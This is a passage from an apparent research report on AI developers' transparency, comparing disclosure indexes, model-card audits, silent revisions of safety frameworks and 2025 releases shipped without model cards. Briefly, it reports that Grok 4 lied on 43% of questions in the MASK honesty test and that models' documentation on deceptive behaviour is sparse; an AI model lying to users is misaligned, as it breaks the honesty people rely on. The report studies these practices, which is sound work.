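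Individual indicators are more useful than averages for identifying norms. All 13 companies published terms of use and a list of prohibited uses, and 12 published results of capability tests. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results alongside the model. None reported how much their test questions overlapped with their training data. Publishing terms of use and publishing capability results would both pass the compliance test for a norm, but self-interest could explain both, since terms of use can help a company defend itself in court and good test results attract customers. Publishing risk evaluations is uncommon, and it is the practice that would need a norm, because it could expose a company to lawsuits.

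Even a high-scoring company can disclose less from one year to the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ computing operations, used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and emitted 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2025 it declined to give any of these figures for its new model, and instead mentioned its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It did not explain the change, so it probably did not feel obliged to publish such figures.

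### How much of the decline is real?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average score fell by 17 points. But only nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their scores show a more complicated pattern than the average does.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
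|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall come from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five developers from the 2024 edition did not return, and they had scored above average, so leaving them out lowers the 2024 average from 57.9 to 55.3. The average for the nine that stayed then fell by 6.1 points, to 49.2. The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5 and brought the overall average down to 40.7.

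The remaining 6.1-point fall depends heavily on which companies are included. Leaving out IBM would increase the average fall to 10.8 points, while leaving out Mistral would reduce it to 2.3. The median change is a fall of 6 points, and seven of the nine companies scored lower.

The researchers also gathered information differently for two of the nine companies. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. The scores of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by only 1.9 points on average. Comparing only those seven is fairer because they all reported both times, but it may understate the loss of transparency, since declining to write a report also makes a company less transparent. Of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025, though it contacted a somewhat different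 and larger set the second time.

The biggest uncertainty comes from changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 are the same in both editions, 55 are new, and the researchers made the other 36 by reworking, splitting or merging older ones. They deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it trained the model for. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for a company's five largest data sources instead of all of them. We can't tell whether the new list is harder overall without scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

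Wan and colleagues also compared companies' answers to the nine unchanged indicators over time, and they give several examples of companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but gave no figure for its next model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, then stopped doing so. Mistral's loss of the point for open weights is a less clear reversal, because its choice of a closed model as its flagship was a decision about its product as well as about disclosure.

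Disclosure probably declined at several companies, most clearly at Meta and OpenAI, but the decline across the industry was probably much smaller than the headline drop. Disclosure also may not have fallen back to its 2023 level. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43. Anthropic is the only one of the six whose report the researchers wrote in both 2023 and 2025, and its score rose from 36 to 46, though on different questions.

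### Does the index change what companies disclose?

Bommasani and colleagues think the index probably contributes to transparency. They say public scores could help journalists, investors and customers put pressure on companies, while the indicators could give companies specific targets and strengthen the position of employees who already want to disclose more. The main evidence is that every company assessed in both of the first two editions published new information in 2024. Some also created internal procedures for preparing their reports.

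The protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is a more recent example. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were meeting the commitment on model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures against theft. The two figures cover different groups of companies, so they don't measure change over time, but the researchers saw some companies disclose their measures during the process in response to the index.

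It is harder to show that an index caused a lasting change. Bommasani and colleagues point to a study of face recognition that had a useful comparison group. A first audit found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two systems not covered by the first audit had gaps about as large as the original ones. Public criticism of the three companies is a plausible explanation for the difference.

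The same comparison for the transparency index gives a different result. In 2024 the eight developers that had also been in the first edition averaged about 58, and the six newcomers averaged about 57. If being publicly ranked in 2023 had pushed companies to disclose more, the newcomers should have scored lower. The invitation to fill in a report, which both groups received, is more likely to have raised their scores. This isn't a clean test, because the newcomers had volunteered to take part and could have read the 2023 results.

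Because the researchers publish every report, a fact that a company discloses only in its report still becomes public, and the collected reports work somewhat like a registry. An emissions figure is equally useful whether a company published it voluntarily or to complete a form. The index can still be criticized for rewarding companies for filling in forms. In 2025 the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the same format. Bommasani and colleagues themselves question whether a fact counts as transparent if a thorough search would not have found it. The bigger problem is that a company may stop disclosing when it loses interest in the form, as seems to have happened with AI21 Labs' figures.

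Another objection is that equal weights treat trivial and important disclosures alike. Disclosing terms of use earns one point, the same as disclosing an evaluation of a model's risks. OpenAI was seventh overall in 2025, but on the ten indicators about risks and how to reduce them, it ties with Anthropic for second place, behind IBM. Any other set of weights would also be a judgement about what matters, and a less obvious one. The researchers publish scores by topic, so readers who care mostly about safety can compare developers on those indicators, though most people will probably see only the total.

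Self-selection is a more serious problem. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part in 2025. One company said that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The first two denied that the expectation applied to them, while the third partly accepted it. Writing reports for companies that refuse is a sensible response, because they then get a score based on public information. That score is usually low, so silence counts as bad news, as in the unraveling model. But the researchers did this for only six companies, and several large ones that refused received no score.

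Finally, large developers may be satisfied with a middling rank. If they only want to avoid embarrassment, an index could push the worst performers to improve without giving the others a reason to. IBM is a counterexample, since it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy, and ranking first supports that message. (Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with both IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues say did not influence the scoring.) Meta is evidence that even the pressure to avoid a low rank is weak. It fell from first to last among the six companies scored in all three editions, and it still took part.

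The 2025 reports also contain some evidence about norms that the scores don't capture. Companies used to leave some answers blank, but now they often acknowledge that they are withholding something or give a reason. For 27 indicators, Anthropic states that the information is proprietary. Amazon acknowledges that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google does the same for 30. Google sometimes gives specific reasons, such as the risk that details of its training data could help someone poison it. Giving reasons was one of the three signs of a norm, but here it is fairly weak evidence, because the form asked a direct question and repeating the same sentence for 27 indicators takes little effort.

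The index seems to get companies to disclose information while they take part. There is much less evidence that it creates an expectation that lasts between editions or reaches companies outside it. A future edition could test this with the indicators that changed in 2025. If the index affects conduct, disclosure should rise faster on the topics it added than on those it dropped.

### Two other ratings

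The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates safety practices more broadly, including disclosure. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

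Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The experts gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, four received lower grades and only Meta a higher one. This supports the view that standards slipped, and the indicators changed less than Stanford's, with 35 of the 37 carried over. But most of them concern safety practices rather than disclosure, and the two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, could have lowered some grades.

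The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In Granovetter's terms, a company that once promised to act alone now has a higher threshold, which makes it less likely that any company will pause first.

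The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shares some of the transparency index's problems. It also gives companies credit for filling in a form, since completing the institute's own survey counts as an indicator of information sharing. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practices.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores models without human raters. A program searches the web for public documents about a model and passes them to three language models. Each labels the information on a topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the program takes the majority label. It then combines the results using fixed weights, including 25% for safety evaluations and 20% for critical risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Models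 from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The largest gap was on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

Mamirov and colleagues argue that public information is the right thing to score because regulators and users have to rely on it. They recognise that developers might write to raise their scores, but reply that vague statements earn less than detailed ones, and that comparisons with other companies and over time would expose selective disclosure. That seems too optimistic, since the language models rate how detailed a text is and cannot check whether it is true. Results from Stanford's own search agent are also a reason for caution. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on about 8. It also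 returned material that only looked relevant, and it took an expert to tell the difference.

Eight companies appear in both the Stanford index and the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (overall) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (information sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B− |
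| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D |

The two indexes rank the companies they share in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). Both put Anthropic first and Mistral and xAI in the bottom half. DeepSeek moves the most, from fourth in Stanford's ranking to seventh in the AI Safety Index. It discloses a fair amount about its model's design and the computing power behind it, which Stanford rewards, but it has published no safety framework. The AI Safety Index leaves out Stanford's three highest scorers because it focuses on companies with the most capable models. So the companies that disclose most are not the "critical" ones, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, for a norm about severe risks.

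The ratings differ most on xAI, which scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The Atlas's emphasis on safety can't explain the gap, because Stanford gave xAI no points for risks or for measures to reduce them. Timing may explain some of it, because Stanford scored an older model, Grok 3, and xAI's November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 deals at length with refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. But the AI Safety Index, which used evidence up to June 2026, gave xAI a D− for risk assessment, and one expert found "gaping holes" in the company's tests. A company that describes limited testing in detail would gain points from a program that scores the completeness of documents.

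Disagreements like this could weaken the pressure that ratings are supposed to create. A developer with a bad score can point to a better one elsewhere, and customers can't easily tell which to believe. Critics of Mistral, which is rated poorly by both Stanford's researchers and the institute's experts, are in a stronger position than critics of xAI, which can cite the Atlas.

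## What large samples of published documents contain

Ratings cover a few dozen companies at most and turn each company's documents into a score. Other researchers have searched or read large numbers of documents to see which parts developers fill in, leave empty or later change. They find that published model cards often omit what Mitchell and colleagues designed them to convey, such as a model's limits and how well it works for different groups.

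### The first large count of model cards

On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicate each standard section.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
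|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had mainly asked for separate results for each group. The most downloaded models had longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards. But 89% of these models' limitations sections contained a disclaimer, which may protect the developer more than it informs the user.

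Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 appeared to come from automated model-building tools, which fill in part of the card automatically. A practice can therefore spread through a software default without anyone feeling bound to follow it. A registry that filled in fields automatically might have the same effect, though the information could still be useful.

The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2% a week, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling. The number of models on the platform was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers who wrote less complete cards could have caused the declines even if established developers weren't dropping those sections.

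### Does a better card attract users?

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had either no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged just under 600 words. The team added 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared these models' weekly downloads, in the three weeks before and after the change, with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

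In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise among the comparison models.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. Chance is a serious alternative, since the batch that showed an effect had only 16 models.

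Even if adding a model card does increase downloads, that would not show that users reward candour. A new card also tells people what a model does and how to run it, which could attract downloads by itself. A developer deciding whether to admit a weakness would need a trial that added a frank limitations section to cards that were already good.

### What later audits found

Model cards have become more common since 2022. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted just over three million models on Hugging Face in September 2026, of which 66% had a card. It checked only that the file existed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all but two of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card.

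The contents have improved much less, if at all. Chae and colleagues found safety-related fields in 75% of those 500 models' documents, but they searched for keywords, and a card can contain the right words without describing any tests. They point out that safety sections often rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested for it or what went wrong. Only 21% of the models came with an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do with a model.

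*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers a wider sample of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The researchers used a program to turn the public information about each model into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's data, licence, limits and other details. The program found technical limitations for 17% of the models, almost exactly the share of cards with a limitations section in 2022, though the two studies used different methods and the match could be partly a coincidence. It found a safety risk assessment for 10% of the models and energy consumption for 19 models. It found no statement of intended use for any model, probably because of a fault in the program.

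An AI bill of materials looks a lot like a registry entry. Almost every entry had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.2%) were more than placeholder text. A registry that only counted completed fields would therefore have reported almost perfect compliance.

In a sample of 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and its number of governance-related keywords, though models from the same developer tended to have similar cards. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards at the top of the rankings, which is compatible with this result because all 500 of Chae and colleagues' models are popular. Still, if pressure from users drove disclosure, one would expect the most heavily used models to stand out.

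Links to research seem to matter more. In Erfan and colleagues' sample, developers included technical limitations for 49% of models with a cited paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither. Researchers may bring the habit of discussing limitations from academic publishing, which would be an example of DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. Developers careful enough to do one of these things may also tend to do all of them.

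### Length, coverage and comparability

The system cards of frontier developers have a different problem, which is that many are very long. In a post for software testers, Workroom Productions (2026) noted that the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessment, while the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, collects 22 recent model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or some two hours of reading each.

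Published documents can be judged on length, coverage (which questions the developer answered), and comparability (whether two developers answered the same question on the same terms). A developer can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

The length of a card is only loosely connected to its coverage of a topic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed 31.5 pages for OpenAI's card on its o3 and o4-mini models, 16 of them on tests for severe risks. Another developer's card, on Hugging Face, was about half as long, at 14.5 pages, but had only one page on such tests.

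Coverage can also shrink even as cards get longer. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 sets of release documents on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A topic got 0 if the developer left it out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results detailed enough to interpret. Reporting became less frequent and less detailed over successive releases from Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

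The average score for environmental costs fell furthest, from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The trend for bias is less clear, because its average score dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the third. Each quarter contains a different mix of developers, so the comparisons within a single company are better evidence of a decline.

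Reuel and colleagues also found that outside evaluators reported in much more detail than developers, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77. The gap probably exaggerates how much more careful the outside evaluators were, because the researchers searched for outside studies of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, while a developer's release document could score zero on every topic it left out.

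Comparability is hardest to achieve, even among developers that disclose a lot. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They used a checklist called STREAM, which McCaslin had helped write and which came out after the three reports. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. For example, no developer gave a sample test question or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

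All three companies used versions of the same virology test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave a margin of error but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no margin of error. The version of the test also affects how models compare. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When the test's creators later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when it probably was.

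In *Model Cards*, Free Systems tried to make recent releases comparable by reducing each to a trading card. The set covers 28 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may give their models different tools or amounts of time to reason, so putting the results side by side on trading cards doesn't make them equivalent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a collection of more than 100,000 results, is also meant to put results into a common format.

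Readers disagree about which documents are substantial. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first Grok model with an extensive model card, but Mamirov and colleagues had already rated xAI's documents among the highest in 2025. A long card may also leave out something that an earlier one included. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, but credits it with disclosing more on that subject than OpenAI or Google.

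### Silent revision

AI developers sometimes revise the commitments in their safety frameworks. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common these are. Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

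A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Suppose a company makes five changes:

| Change to the framework | What the company tells readers | Classification |
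|---|---|---|
| Tests take place every six months instead of every three | "We will now test half as often" | Announced |
| The board must approve each release (new) | "We have added board approval" | Announced |
| Outside experts "may" review results, instead of "must" | "We have updated our approach to external review" | Partially announced |
| Security checks no longer cover contractors | "We have clarified our security measures" | Partially announced |
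| The promise to publish test results is gone | Nothing | Silent |

The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes = (1 + 2) / 5 = 60%

lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 1 / 5 = 20%

Zhu could calculate these rates for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four are revisions by xAI, which published no account of them.

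| Revision | Form of the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
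| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

For about a third of the changes, the company mentioned the general subject but didn't say what had changed. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. It made this discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change.

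These averages leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Including them would lower the rates, since those revisions had no undisclosed edits. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

Across all 12 pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are counted as material changes, the share falls to just under half.

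Companies were less open about weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu considers two explanations. People who write changelogs may record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, but this would not by itself make weakenings harder to find. Organisations may also describe themselves to outsiders more favourably than their conduct warrants, which fits the pattern better. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because staff may just be keener to talk about what they added.

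The proposed remedy is a legal duty to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu argues that California's law and the EU's code of practice ask companies to explain their revisions, which they can do in general terms. There is some evidence that lists would work better. Across eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to omit less (a rank correlation of −0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated with omissions (−0.24), and the sample is too small to establish either figure precisely. For Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed all five material changes, but the two written summaries published with it missed two.

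The duty would be easy to meet, since a company already has both versions. It would not stop a company from weakening its framework or hiding an important change among dozens of trivial ones, but one attentive critic would be enough to find the change and tell everyone else.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu is its sole author and no other person coded the documents. Zhu used a version of Claude for the first pass, reviewed a large share of the results, and used other Claude models to repeat parts of the work. The study therefore relied partly on a model made by Anthropic to assess Anthropic and its competitors, although Zhu has published the coding for others to check. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. It matched Zhu's much more often on which changes the company had not mentioned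 at all, so the lenient rate is more dependable.

The results also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Eight revisions by six companies are too few to rank the companies, and without figures from other industries we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high.

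### What the documents reveal about norms

Publishing a model card is common enough to count as a norm, at least among the most popular models on Hugging Face, but reporting limitations and safety tests is not. This is probably because anyone can quickly see whether a card exists, while judging its contents takes time and expertise. Developers that learn what is expected by watching each other will tend to copy the practices that are easiest to observe.

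There is also little sign of complaints, the second test. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than a million discussion threads on Hugging Face for references to the EU's AI Act, which requires some developers to document their models. They found only 15 threads in which a user accused someone of breaking it. One user started ten of these, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them. The search would have missed anyone who complained about a poor card without mentioning the law, but it found little evidence that the community polices its members' documentation.

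A company can appear to follow the norm by continuing to publish its safety framework while weakening the promises in it. Critics objected when companies loosened their pledges to pause development, but those changes were prominent, and Anthropic had explained its own at length. Few people would notice that Anthropic's revision also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, because Anthropic did not mention it in its explanation.

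Outsiders can discover such changes only if they can still find the old text. Zhu could not retrieve three versions that were once public, and on nine occasions a company replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it against the old versions. A registry that kept a dated copy of every version would let readers make that check and find changes the company didn't announce.

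## Why developers publish, delay or omit documentation: release episodes and interviews

Published documents seldom explain why developers left information out. Their reasons are easier to find when a company releases a model without the expected document, because critics complain and the company usually responds. These episodes show the excuses companies give and the penalties they face, but rarely what made a company publish. They also can't show how often developers skip documentation, because a missing model card for an obscure model usually goes unreported.

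### Three missing cards in 2025

| Model and release | Who objected | The company's reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | An AI governance expert, activists, 60 UK lawmakers | The release was "experimental" | Short card after 22 days, longer report in June |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | AI researchers | It was not a frontier model | No card, but a web page of safety results |
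| xAI's Grok 4, July | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Card dated 20 August |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing those risks. PauseAI, the activist group behind the later complaint, set out a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was experimental. This was a weak excuse, since anyone could use the model for free and Google was advertising that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins".

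Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, with a version of the model that it called a preview. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.

The lawmakers' letter came four months later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the lawmakers called the delay a failure to honour the Seoul commitments. Google told Nolan and TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had declined to say whether the institute had tested the model. The letter therefore seems to have led Google to disclose one new fact, though to reporters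 rather than in the model card. The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would stop companies from avoiding the rule by calling a release experimental.

OpenAI disputed that the rule covered GPT-4.1. AllSides (2025), a site that compares news coverage, quotes the company's statement that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Nolan adds that OpenAI pointed to the better results of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Earlier promises give this argument some support. At the White House in July 2023, OpenAI and others had agreed to publish reports on major public models more powerful than the current state of the art, and GPT-4.1 arguably wasn't one. But a model can do harm without being the most capable, and within weeks OpenAI was offering GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version to everyone.

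OpenAI later partly addressed the problem. It launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. This is some evidence that OpenAI thought others were entitled to such results, though it may simply have wanted better publicity.

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too, but it did not reply when a reporter asked whether a system card for Grok 4 existed. The fullest account is by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the same complaint, and Futurism reports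 that Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that do publish cards.

These objections are better evidence of a norm than the lawmakers' letter, because they come from xAI's peers and appeal to what other developers do. But rivals gain from making a competitor look careless, and Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared about six weeks after the model. It identifies biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 scored at least 60%, against 22% for human experts. xAI had therefore kept its most worrying result from the public for the first six weeks in which people were using the model.

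Critics then turned to the content of the safety framework that xAI published at the same time. The framework allows a model's release if the model lies on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK, and Grok 4 lied on 43%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks the framework is meant to address.

Criticism from rivals or EU law may have prompted the card. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that same August, and the card mentions that customers in the EU can use Grok 4. xAI has continued to publish cards, including the *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026. But the news site Forkast suggests that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without anything comparable to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

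The visible penalty in all three episodes was bad publicity, which was apparently enough to make each company publish some kind of document, but not on time.

Staff can also penalize a developer by leaving. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson criticized the culture as a whole, so his criticism doesn't show that OpenAI broke a documentation norm, but losing the person in charge of the reports harms the company more directly than a critical article does.

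### Gemini 3.5 and the length of Google's reports

By 2026, people were complaining less about missing model cards at Google than about thin ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) came out in May, but when critics argued online in July over the length of Google's safety reports, some wrongly claimed that Gemini 3.5 had no card. The card is only seven pages long, and on nine subjects, including training data, known limitations and safety policies, it refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash. The page for the next model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on limitations. Readers therefore have to consult three documents to find everything Google has disclosed about the limitations of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

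Some of this is reasonable. Gemini 3.5 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Flash, and repeating the same paragraphs would lengthen the card without adding information. Google also explains why it did not run its full set of tests for severe risks. It had already tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a generally more capable model, and found that the model reached none of the danger levels in Google's safety framework. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no important new capabilities by comparison, so Google concluded that it was unlikely to reach them either. Google tested the risk of cyberattacks separately because earlier models in the series had come close to the danger level for it.

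Google's argument resembles OpenAI's about GPT-4.1, but it is much easier to dispute because Google put it in a card and backed part of it with a test.

Google's reporting of safety results in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card is harder to defend. The card gives only changes from Gemini 3 Flash, such as −3.9% on text safety, so readers can't work out how often either model breaks the company's policies. Google also says that it has improved its tests and that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

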